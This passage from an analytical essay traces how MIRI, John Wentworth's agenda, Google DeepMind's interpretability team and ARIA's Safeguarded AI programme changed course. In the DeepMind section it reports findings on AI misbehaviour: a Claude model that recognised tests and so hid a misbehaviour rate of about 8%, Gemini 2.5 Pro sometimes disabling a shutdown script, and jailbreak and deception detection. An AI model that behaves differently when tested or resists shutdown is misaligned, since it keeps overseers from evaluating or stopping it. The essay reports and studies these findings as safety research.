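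The small number of attempts is a good reason not to be certain that the problem is hopeless. The historical examples are weaker support, because the reader chose cases in which somebody made the breakthrough. Estimating how often a breakthrough comes within a decade also requires counting the confused fields that stayed confused.

Another reader, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, thought MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and was now overconfident about how hard the problem was. This reader put the probability of "doom" from failed alignment, meaning extinction or the loss of most of the future's potential value, at about 50%, and thought that was still more than enough to justify something like a pause in AI development. By contrast, a MIRI staff member in the same discussion would have been much less keen on government intervention without the premise that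 nobody will solve alignment in time.

### How agent foundations ended at MIRI

The 2020 announcement led at least one reader to confuse the failed programme with agent foundations. The reader wrote in an online discussion that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that the institute was scaling back only the research directions begun in 2017 and was still working on agent foundations. The reader then explained that they had used the term for any research into the basic nature of agency, and had meant that MIRI was moving away from the approach it considered most promising.

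The confusion is understandable, because Soares had written in 2018 that the new research approached the same sort of problem from new angles, and that people who weren't excited by MIRI's earlier theories probably wouldn't be excited by it either. But agent foundations continued at MIRI for another three and a half years, and MIRI gave a different reason for ending it.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. AI capabilities had progressed rapidly, and Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI praised the team for "some stellar work" and didn't mention a flawed theory or slower progress than expected. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it continue as an independent, separately funded group under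 MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways. Abram Demski, a team member, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he was getting back to thinking about the most important things, though he had no funding yet.

Of all MIRI's decisions, this one comes closest to a timeline update, though it probably isn't purely one. A farewell notice is unlikely to list a team's shortcomings, and a staff member had written elsewhere that the research had "stuttered a bit" as the team went remote and its membership changed. The belief that present-day humans shouldn't attempt alignment would also count against agent foundations, however long the timeline. Still, the reason MIRI gave in 2024 was that AI was advancing too fast for agent foundations, and someone who confused the two programmes would wrongly conclude that it had failed as research in 2020.

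### New research in 2020, more time in 2024

In 2020 MIRI responded by looking for better research. It considered hosting several approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or using ideas from the failed programme in new projects. Some of the affected staff left, some tried to rescue the old work, and others explored alternatives. The search continued through 2021 and 2022 but produced no plan that MIRI's leaders wanted to put most of their effort into.

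By January 2024 MIRI's main aim was to gain time by getting the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. A halt would delay the arrival of such AI, whereas the search for new research was meant to raise the chance of success for any given arrival date.

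The two responses fit the reasons MIRI gave, as they should if different causes call for different remedies. But the choice of policy doesn't prove that MIRI's leaders blamed a lack of time. Someone who expects nothing from present-day alignment research could also favour a halt, because it would leave time for human enhancement. MIRI also changed course because politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected.

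Because of that reaction, MIRI described the world's situation in January 2024 as a little less bleak than it had seemed a year earlier, even though it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Someone who followed only MIRI's view of the risk of catastrophe would have seen a small improvement and missed the loss of confidence in research.

At the end of 2024, MIRI explained the whole change by saying that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024). Taken alone, this could mean that the research had disappointed or that the disaster was coming sooner. But MIRI also said that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public warnings and governance in 2023. The first cuts came well before ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those models can't have caused them.

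MIRI has not returned to its earlier priorities since. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) described a communications team of about seven full-time employees and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, close to its 2020 peak of $7.7 million, so it had mainly changed what it spent money on. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, a category that included most of its governance work.

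The central claim of MIRI's campaign no longer includes a date. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 can accept this as readily as someone who expects it in 2030, if they think techniques and understanding will have changed little by then.

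MIRI's work in 2026 followed the same course. Its fundraiser, which closed at the end of 2025, raised $3.4 million including matched donations, about 56% of its target. Further large gifts helped to roughly triple its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). In June MIRI introduced AI StopWatch, a news and analysis service that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy. *Announcing* (2026) says MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become more open to its warnings about long-term risks. In October MIRI updated a policy memo on China's willingness to take part in global AI governance. In early 2020, before the first cuts, MIRI had expected to have a research team of 20.

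## John Wentworth's yearly plan: an agenda that states its own schedule

MIRI gave no success estimates for its research. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on many of the same questions about agency, has published the odds that his agenda will succeed and an estimate of how long it would take. He has also published a progress report at the end of every year since 2021. In his first post, *The Plan* (2021), he blamed MIRI's slow progress on questions that were too narrow. MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AGI with certain guaranteed properties, while Wentworth wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria, cats and markets. He expected the general theory to be easier to find because researchers can check it against agents that already exist.

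### From natural abstractions to an AI's goals

The agenda depends on what Wentworth calls natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds will arrive at much the same concepts if they learn about the same world. His standard example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer can soon predict only what follows from the gas's total energy, volume and number of molecules. This limit applies equally to a person, an alien and a superintelligent machine, so all of them have reason to describe the gas with the same few quantities. Wentworth thinks that concepts such as "tree" work in a similar way.

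If so, a neural network trained on data about the world should contain concepts that people could recognise, but finding them is hard. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth complains that researchers who study the inside of networks tend to decide in advance what represents a concept, such as a single neuron, and then find that the neuron responds to several unrelated things. With a theory of natural abstraction, they would know which structures to look for. Developers could then look through an AI's own concepts for a good goal and write it into the process the AI uses to search for plans, which Wentworth calls "retargeting the search".

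Wentworth's goal in 2021 was for the AI to learn human values. A year later he was also considering corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and had decided that experiments should settle which goals an AI can naturally represent. His daily research stayed the same, because every candidate goal requires an understanding of abstraction. His estimates from different years are therefore about more or less the same project.

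The project's main result so far is the theory of natural latents, from 2023. A latent is a quantity that an observer infers rather than measures directly. It is natural if it meets two conditions, at least approximately. You can work it out from any one of several parts of a system, and once you know it, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the others. The energy of the gas is an example, since you can work it out from the state of the gas at any one of many moments. A natural latent captures all the information that spreads through the system. Wentworth's earlier mathematics needed infinite systems and worked poorly with approximations. Natural latents removed both obstacles, which made it reasonable to try the theory on a real network.

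### Five years of estimates

In 2021 Wentworth gave his plan "better than a 50/50 chance" of working before AGI kills everyone. He also mentioned 10–15 years, which he explains in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) was his median for the arrival of AGI. Many people could mistake this for the time the research needs, and Wentworth encouraged that reading when he wrote later in that post of solving alignment in the next "10-15 (well, now 9-14) years". The Bayesian Conspiracy podcast advertised it that way in its interview *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023).

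In the post, he also reveals a separate completion time that he had kept private in 2021. He had guessed that the plan would take about eight years, with three for the core theory and five for making it work in practice. By December 2022 his guess was seven. This change is about the research, while the change from "10–15" to "9–14" only means that a year had passed and the expected arrival date had stayed the same.

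| End of year | Completion time | Odds | Expected arrival of AGI | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 8 years (published in 2022) | Above 50% that the plan works in time | Median of 10–15 years | Theory of abstraction ready for first practical tests |
| 2022 | About 7 years | Slightly higher, no figure | 9–14 years, by implication | Theory faster than expected, practice slightly slower |
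| 2023 | No figure | No figure | No figure | Natural latents |
| 2024 | No figure, but needs 3–4 times the productivity | Below 50% for a good outcome | About 10 years, or 2–3 if current methods suffice | More theory, failed attempt at an image editor |
| 2025 | No figure | No figure | No figure | Searching for the next piece of the theory |

On the 2021 figures, the research would finish around the end of 2029 and AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2036, leaving two to seven years for delays. Wentworth expected to need some of that time. He based the eight years on his gut feeling about the rate of progress, but when he set his odds, he allowed for the likelihood that things would go worse than that.

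### Counting down the years

A series like this allows a simple check. Let *R_t* be the years of work that a researcher thinks are left at the end of year *t*. The expected completion date is then

$$C_t=t+R_t$$

If the research is on schedule, *R_t* falls by one each year and *C_t* stays the same. If the odds still drop, the cause must be an earlier deadline or something else the schedule leaves out, such as a new doubt that the idea can work. If *R_t* stops falling, the work is taking longer than the researcher predicted, which is evidence about the agenda whether or not the deadline has changed.

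Wentworth's plan passed this check in its first year, since his estimate fell from eight years in 2021 to seven in 2022, and both give 2029. This is weak evidence, though, because the estimate fell by exactly one year even though his research was behind schedule. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of 2022, and admitted that this "basically didn't happen". He had also spent less time on research than he planned, because he accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop and trained new researchers.

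His explanation was that theory had gone considerably faster than expected and made up for the rest. He noted that fast theory and slow practice can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but the difference was too small to worry him yet. His explanation may well be right, but a researcher who simply subtracts a year every December would produce the same figure, and nobody outside the project can tell which happened from the number alone.

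Milestones are harder to adjust afterwards than the countdown, and the one for the core theory gives clearer evidence. The three years planned for that theory ran out at the end of 2024. A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth suggested that natural latents might be the first core mathematical piece of the future theory. His main aim was now to find the next piece, a search he called "wide open, very exploratory". He had always expected theory and practice to overlap, so the three years were never a strict deadline. But the work was clearly unfinished after four years, and that delay does not depend on when AGI arrives.

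The 2024 estimate also suggests that the time needed to finish had grown. Under the original schedule, Wentworth would have had about five years of work left at the end of that year. Instead he wrote that he and his collaborator David Lorell would need to be three to four times as productive to feel that they were basically on track. He didn't convert this into years, but a rough conversion is possible, since someone who must work *m* times as fast to finish in *D* years would need *mD* years at their present pace. If being on track meant finishing by 2029, the remaining work would take 15 to 20 years at the 2024 pace. If it meant finishing before AGI arrives in about ten years, it would take 30 to 40.

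Wentworth expected to speed up, so these are not his own forecasts. He thought working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, and that a second gain of that size was "very plausible", especially if they could get regular feedback from practical tests. In their first serious attempt to get that feedback, they spent three to four months on an image editor meant to let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for example by moving one person's head. They tried the quickest method at every step, hoping to learn something even if the editor failed. It failed, they learned little, and Wentworth called the project a pretty major mistake. Several weeks on a natural-latent approach to simulating fluids also produced nothing notable.

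### Missing colleagues

Much of the shortfall may come from work that other people didn't do. *The Plan* relied heavily on the whole field of alignment going from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools, which Wentworth expected within about five years. In 2022 this seemed to be happening faster than expected, because two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived at roughly the same problem as Wentworth. He gave a 40% chance that the field would turn mainly to decoding the internal language of neural networks within one or two years.

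By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope of the wider change. He and Lorell now assumed that they would have to do more of the work themselves, with help from fewer people on narrower projects. When a reader asked whether putting the theory into practice had proved harder than he expected, he answered that it had been "pretty on-par". Having to do his colleagues' share as well may explain how he could still be far behind.

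It is debatable whether losing this help is bad news about the agenda. The theory could be correct even if few people want to work on it. But Wentworth had expected researchers to converge on abstraction because the problem blocks so many approaches to alignment. Most of them work on other things instead, which is at least mild evidence that the problem is less central than he believed. He concluded instead that the field had made a mistake by concentrating on language models. He prefers networks that generate images because pixels are closer to the physical world than words are.

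### The odds fall below even

At the end of 2024, Wentworth had no firm number for the chance of a good outcome, but he put it "definitely below 50%". His 2021 estimate was instead of the chance that his plan would work. The two can be compared because, if the plan would bring about a good outcome, its chance of working can't be higher than the chance of a good outcome. So the plan's chance of working must also have dropped below 50%.

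Wentworth attributed the drop in his estimate to his lost hope for the field, not to shorter timelines. His dates are consistent with this. He thought the excitement about OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 was probably overblown, in which case AI that can improve itself in general ways was about ten years away, or roughly 2034. That is within the range he gave in 2021 for the arrival of AGI. His estimate would have changed even if he still expected AI in the same year as before, so this was not purely a timeline update.

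The deadline could still have contributed to his lower estimate. Wentworth also saw a real possibility that models like o1 and o3 would lead to self-improving AI in two to three years, and he wrote that his timeline had become more sharply divided between that case and a longer one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gave the plan a 60% chance with ten years to go and almost none with three. If he put the probability of the short timeline at 30%, his overall estimate would be 42%. Such a change in dates would take his estimate from above one half to below it without any bad news about the research. He published neither the probability of each case nor his conditional estimates, so his own explanation is the only evidence against this reading.

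The deadline has much less influence on what he works on. He wrote in both 2021 and 2023 that he would change strategy substantially only if AGI were about 18 to 24 months away, which is how long he would allow for building something from the best understanding available. While AGI is further away than that, he expects even partial progress on the foundations to be worth more than anything else he could do. A timeline update could therefore halve his odds of success without changing his research plan.

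### Readers' doubts about the theory

One reader of the 2025 update thought natural latents were far too little progress for someone who believed he was within a factor of three or four of being on track. The reader hadn't followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024, but thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to the most general principles, an error Francis Bacon had warned against. For instance, natural latents seemed to the reader to lump together a particular tree and the category "tree", which beginners in formal semantics learn to keep apart. The reader recommended studying individual words closely before looking for a general theory.

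The methods Wentworth described two years earlier answer part of this objection. He and Lorell regularly discuss how the mathematics would apply to test cases, such as a solid object simulated on a computer in four different ways. They have also programmed tests in simple models from physics and chemistry. These are more than a few examples, but most are simple physical systems. The critic expected the most trouble from concepts such as love and humour, which may depend on how human minds are built. If an AI with a different kind of mind lacks these concepts, no one could find them inside it, and the agenda's chance of success would stay low even with a late deadline. Wentworth might then have to choose a goal other than human values.

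A second reader agreed with the criticism and doubted that a definitive theory of concepts exists, any more than a formula for a strong economy does. This reader estimated that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell. The first critic strongly disagreed and ranked Wentworth third among thinkers on alignment philosophy, but was unsure whether his mathematics was useful.

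The second reader also questioned whether anyone could retarget the search, because a mind's values may be spread so messily through it that changing them precisely is about as hard as writing a new mind. Another commenter replied that people can easily imagine having different goals and plan for them almost as well as for their real ones, which suggests that the ability to plan is fairly separate from the goals. After a few hours' thought, the second reader became somewhat more optimistic about pointing a mind at a well-defined research problem, but still saw major additional obstacles to giving an AI human values.

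## Interpretability at Google DeepMind: negative results and a change of aim

Wentworth hopes developers will find the concepts inside an AI and use them to rewrite its goal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read neural networks directly, without waiting for a theory like his. Their field grew from a handful of people around 2020 to a couple of hundred in 2025. Neel Nanda, one of its best-known members, leads a team at Google DeepMind that gave up the field's most ambitious goal in 2025. The team published no success estimates, but it explained in more detail than MIRI did which of its reasons for the change depend on when AGI arrives.

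A network contains billions of fixed numbers called parameters. When it processes a prompt, each layer computes more lists of numbers, called activations. Nanda explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that researchers can read all of these numbers but don't know what they mean.

Researchers can run experiments on a network that would be impossible on a brain. For example, they can ask it which sport Michael Jordan plays, ask the same about the baseball player Babe Ruth, and copy the activations of one part from the first run into the second. If the answer for Ruth changes to basketball, that part probably holds the relevant knowledge.

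The field's ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a network so thoroughly that researchers could give strong assurances about it, for instance that it isn't deceiving its users. Partial understanding isn't enough, because the deception might come from the part that nobody understands. Early results made the aim look possible. Nanda studied a small network that had learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2) and worked out from its parameters that it used an unexpected method based on trigonometry. He thought the same approach had a good chance of failing on large models, but that the possible benefit made it worth trying.

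### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single numbers in the activations, like the neurons in Wentworth's complaint, often respond to several unrelated things, because a network may represent millions of concepts with lists of perhaps 10,000 numbers. Each concept tends to correspond to a direction, a particular pattern across the whole list, and researchers have to find these directions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that searches for them. Researchers record the main network's activations on a large amount of text. One half of the SAE converts each list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list of perhaps 100,000 numbers, called features, nearly all of which should be zero. The other half tries to rebuild the original list by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

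$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,n(x)$$

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt list, *n(x)* is the number of active features, and *λ* is the penalty for each one. The two terms reward accuracy and sparsity, respectively. Afterwards, people or another AI model look at the passages that activate a feature and try to describe what the passages have in common.

Two groups showed in 2023 that this works at least partly. Anthropic's researchers found three features for Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, in a tiny one-layer network. SAEs became very popular in the field during 2024. Nanda's team trained a large public collection of them for Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, using about as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

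Sparse features aren't always meaningful, though. Suppose a network represents both "starts with E" and "is the word elephant". Two features should be active on "elephant", but an SAE can activate just one by learning the odd feature "starts with E, except for elephant". Larger SAEs capture more concepts, but even the largest that Nanda had heard of, with at least 12 million features, had problems.

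### The harmful-request test

Nobody has a list of a network's true concepts to check an SAE against. Researchers can measure how accurately an SAE rebuilds the network's activations, but they don't know how accurate it must be to catch deception. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on Nanda's team, therefore tested SAEs on a practical task and published the results in March 2025.

The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, including requests with a jailbreak, a piece of text designed to get past a model's refusals. The researchers added harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

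The team compared SAEs with linear probes, a much older technique that requires less compute. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and researchers set the weights using labelled examples. The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, while a detector built from a few meaningful features should have fewer accidental patterns to learn.

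The linear probe instead did better than the SAE detectors on unfamiliar prompts. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Those using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

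The team also trained a linear probe on activations that an SAE had rebuilt. Using these activations lowered the probe's score by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts, enough to rank about one pair in twenty wrongly instead of one in a thousand. The SAE had evidently lost information that the probe needed.

SAEs did help by revealing that the harmless examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have used question marks as a shortcut. The researchers fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe and made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods can also spot such faults. They had wanted SAEs to win, according to their *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, but the promising results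 kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both studies, so the second isn't a fully independent confirmation. But other researchers also got poor results. Apollo Research, for example, found that linear probes beat SAEs at detecting deceptive behaviour. Smith and colleagues didn't consider any single negative result strong evidence, since nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs best. They were more worried by the shortage of clear successes, which should have been easy to find if SAEs were a big step forward. They stopped prioritising SAE research but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

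### A failed technique and a failing agenda

These results are evidence about the research, not the deadline. They mainly concern one technique, and a research agenda can continue after one of its techniques fails. How much the failure sets back the agenda depends on its cause.

Suppose there are three independent routes to full understanding, each with a 10% chance of success (the numbers are invented). The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If SAEs are one of the routes and turn out not to work, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. But if SAEs failed because networks contain no clean concepts to find, the other two routes are probably less likely to work too. If their chances drop to 3% each, the chance that at least one works falls to about 6%.

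Smith and colleagues considered explanations of both kinds. Their SAEs may have learned some concepts badly or missed them, which better training might fix. Or Gemma 2 may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled. They suspected that both contributed. The linear probe's success is encouraging for interpretability more broadly, because the information was present in a form simple enough to extract with a weighted sum. The experiment left the team more excited about probes and less excited about SAEs.

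SAEs also do better when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, and the winning team used an SAE. Nanda concluded that SAEs are useful for generating unexpected hypotheses, while probes are better for concepts that researchers can already illustrate with examples.

Evidence counts against the whole agenda only if it concerns obstacles that most techniques would face. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda's team, describes several. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Developers can build networks that are easier to understand, but the team saw no sign that this would become efficient enough for leading models. The team thinks networks have some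 clear structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter. Most successes have come from studying the clear structure.

AI progress has given interpretability researchers far more to explain than when the field began, because current models reason at length, use tools and hold long conversations. In the pace formula from the MIRI case, this increases *W*, the amount of work left, but doesn't change *D*, the years until AGI. Rapid AI progress can therefore hurt interpretability's prospects even if nobody's expected date for AGI changes.

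### Nanda's change of mind

Nanda had already lost hope in the ambitious aim when he recorded his interview in July 2025. He said the idea that researchers could fully understand a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way to understand a model well enough to provide the robust guarantees that some people want, and he didn't think any other field could provide them either.

Wiblin, who hosted the interview, put this differently in the podcast's written introduction. He wrote that the barriers are too great to get there "in time", before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman AI. Someone who read only the introduction might think that Nanda changed his mind mainly because time was short. But when Nanda explained the change in the interview, he talked about the complexity and messiness of models and didn't mention a deadline.

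He also said that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one. If asked for its chance of success before and after this change, he might well have given a higher figure the second time because his definition of success had become easier to meet, even though his hopes for the original aim, already low, had fallen. Two estimates of success are comparable only if they define success the same way.

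### Reasons for the change of aim

In its December post, the team said it would now choose problems that matter for making AGI go well, find tasks on today's models that track progress on them, and try the simplest methods first. Its main example, also used in Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% in the company's tests, but largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

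The direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as to testing, in which case subtracting it would itself have caused some of the misbehaviour. The DeepMind team doubted this but considered it important to check.

The team's reasons for changing its aim can be sorted by how they would fare if AGI were 30 years away.

| Reason | Kind of reason | With AGI 30 years away |
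|---|---|---|
| Ambitious work had made disappointing progress | Research results | Still holds |
| Regular tests on concrete tasks speed up research | Lesson from the team's own research | Still holds |
| Current models show behaviour worth studying | Better test cases | Holds in part |
| The team's skills suit neglected safety problems | Comparative advantage | Holds while the problems stay neglected |
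| AGI may arrive within 2–5 years | Deadline | No longer holds |

The team learned the value of regular tests largely from its work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and later thought it had made slow progress because it had measured reconstruction and sparsity instead of usefulness. This lesson doesn't depend on short timelines. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, but it said that frequent feedback would still matter if AGI were 20 years away.

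Better test cases have improved research opportunities, because models now show behaviour that earlier researchers could only imagine. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Such cases are most valuable if dangerous AI will resemble current models, which the team thought likely if AGI comes soon. They would probably lose some of their relevance over 30 years, so this reason for the change of aim also depends partly on the deadline.

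Comparative advantage is a reason to move people between projects, but it doesn't make the ambitious aim less likely to succeed. The team thought too few interpretability researchers worked on practical problems, and that one more person would probably do more good there. If enough people followed the team's advice, this reason would no longer apply, regardless of when AGI arrives.

Short timelines did matter to the team. It thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to make work that pays off in that window especially valuable, and it accepted that readers confident in very long timelines wouldn't share all of its urgency. Still, the disappointing results and the need for feedback would probably have changed its approach even if it had expected AGI in 2045.

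They might not have been enough to make practical work the better choice in every case. Suppose full understanding would be worth 100 points and a set of useful partial tools 20. If AGI is five years away, full understanding might have a 1% chance and the tools 50%, so their expected values are 1 and 10 points. If AGI is 30 years away, the chances might be 20% and 60%, so the expected values are 20 and 12 points and full understanding is the better aim. These numbers are invented, and the team would probably dispute them, because it doubts that long projects without milestones get very far. But it also wrote that it couldn't rule out success for more ambitious goals "with time and investment", so it still left some chance that they would succeed if AGI arrives late.

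Some readers nevertheless took the post as a response to short timelines. One thought it fitted a common mood in which researchers believe there is no time left for the real work and settle for what they can still do. This reader wanted more researchers to move into policy and activism to gain time, which would help with short timelines but wouldn't make networks less messy. Another reader considered the outcome entirely foreseeable. This reader had been most sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and had left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems in 2021.

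### The case for the ambitious aim

A few days after the DeepMind post, Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argued against giving up on the ambitious aim. Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion. He expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he thinks researchers need knowledge that will carry over to it. In his view, if they don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working.

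Gao agreed with the DeepMind team that a field needs regular feedback, but thought ambitious work already had it. One test is to keep the parts of a network that supposedly explain a behaviour, replace the activity of every other part with its average, and check whether the behaviour remains. By such measures, he saw rapid progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with over 1,500 channels, in more than two dozen components of 64 channels each. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

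The comparison makes the newer method look better than it is, because Gao's group trains new, sparser networks that are easier to understand, while the 2022 researchers explained an existing one. Gao acknowledged this, though he guessed that the method could be extended to existing models. He also accepted that the method itself can't scale up to the most advanced models. His next goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and he hopes researchers would learn from it how to interpret GPT-2.

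He also reported that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. He takes this to mean that the field can improve a lot before it runs out of good measures. It also means that those tests can't yet show whether anyone is making progress, so researchers have to rely on weaker ones. The DeepMind team would judge ambitious work, like everything else, by whether it helps with practical tasks.

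A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible at all, because AI models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Researchers could aim for more reliable answers instead, but the commenter saw little reason to call that work ambitious. If the commenter is right, the chance of full understanding stays near zero however late AGI arrives, though extra years could still help with the weaker goal.

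Another commenter defended the ambitious aim partly because they thought there might be enough time to pursue it, with AGI plausibly more than a few years away. They considered an agenda promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its results look very limited today. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could agree with this assessment of the research and still favour practical work.

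One reader of the DeepMind post objected to its ten-year premise on different grounds, arguing that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. The reader asked what Newton or Darwin would have achieved if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Darwin began his notebooks on evolution in 1837 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, so a strict ten-year limit would have ruled out his project. But he spent much of that time checking his ideas against barnacles, pigeons and other evidence, which is close to the regular feedback the team wants. The example is therefore a better argument against a fixed deadline than against frequent tests.

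The team partly agreed with this objection. It accepted that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, though its members disagreed about how much of the field. But it thought that because researchers enjoy this work, they already did more of it than its value justified.

### After the pivot

Three weeks after the post, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of interpretability tools that includes SAEs. Other researchers looked for methods between the two positions. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) agrees with the pragmatists that interpretability must be tested against real behaviour and data, but argues that both camps miss something.

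*Automated interp Research Agenda*, a January 2026 agenda from Oxford, treats the weaknesses of SAEs as a reason to change methods. It suggests that researchers might need to rethink the basic units of a network's computation, or that they could question and edit models in ordinary language, which is easier for people such as doctors who use AI to help with a diagnosis. It also warns that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of how it reached its answer, so researchers still need to check what happens inside the model.

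This warning also applies to the simple methods that worked for the DeepMind team. Nanda has helped to show that some models give inconsistent answers about which of two elements has the higher atomic number when the order of the elements changes, and produce a plausible explanation each time. He still thinks written reasoning is useful for catching a model that needs to reason at length to carry out a harmful plan.

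The ambitious aim remained far off even for very small networks. AlgZoo, which appeared the same month, is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each that nobody had fully interpreted. Their small size removes many of the practical difficulties of studying a leading model, so a lack of computing power can't explain the failure to interpret them. Better methods might still succeed, and researchers can keep trying whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2056.

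## The Safeguarded AI programme: a new route with the vision unchanged

Interpretability researchers look inside a network to find out whether people can rely on it. The Safeguarded AI programme aims to let people use a powerful network without understanding it, by having a computer check a mathematical proof about its output. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million behind the programme, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled a central part of the programme, but said its conviction in the vision "remains unchanged".

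### How the proofs would work

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, thought ordinary safety tests were too weak. Evaluators ask a model a finite list of questions and count the unsafe answers. An unsafe answer proves that there is a problem, but a clean result is little comfort about questions nobody asked. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wanted a guarantee for every situation in an infinite family. If *I* is the family of plausible starting conditions and *p* is the highest acceptable risk, the guarantee is

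$$P(\text{harm}\mid C)\le p\quad\text{for every }C\in I$$

To prove this for an AI that runs an electricity grid, engineers first need a world model, a mathematical description of how supply, demand and power lines affect each other. They also need a safety specification written in terms of that model. The specification might limit the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. People write and audit both with help from AI.

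A powerful AI, kept in a secure facility, then designs a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. Finding the proof is hard, but a small, simple program can check it. The AI doesn't have to be honest, because a false proof fails the check. Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper". If the proof fails while the controller is running, a more cautious backup takes over.

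Dalrymple divided the work into three areas and aimed each at a claim that sceptics make. The tools area would build the modelling language, the proof checker and the software around them. ARIA planned to spend £14.2 million on the software and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and made separate grants for theory and social science. The machine-learning area would adapt leading AI models to write world models and find proofs. ARIA's 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £1 million for planning this work and £18 million for the main work. The applications area would put the results to use. ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4 million for its first phase and £8.4 million for its second.

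| Area | Claim it was meant to refute | Outcome by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | Expanded with the £18 million |
| Machine learning | Training AI that provably meets a specification wouldn't be competitive | Main phase cancelled |
| Applications | Even if such AI existed, nobody would use it | First phase continues, second replaced by cybersecurity projects |

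### The fifteen-year condition

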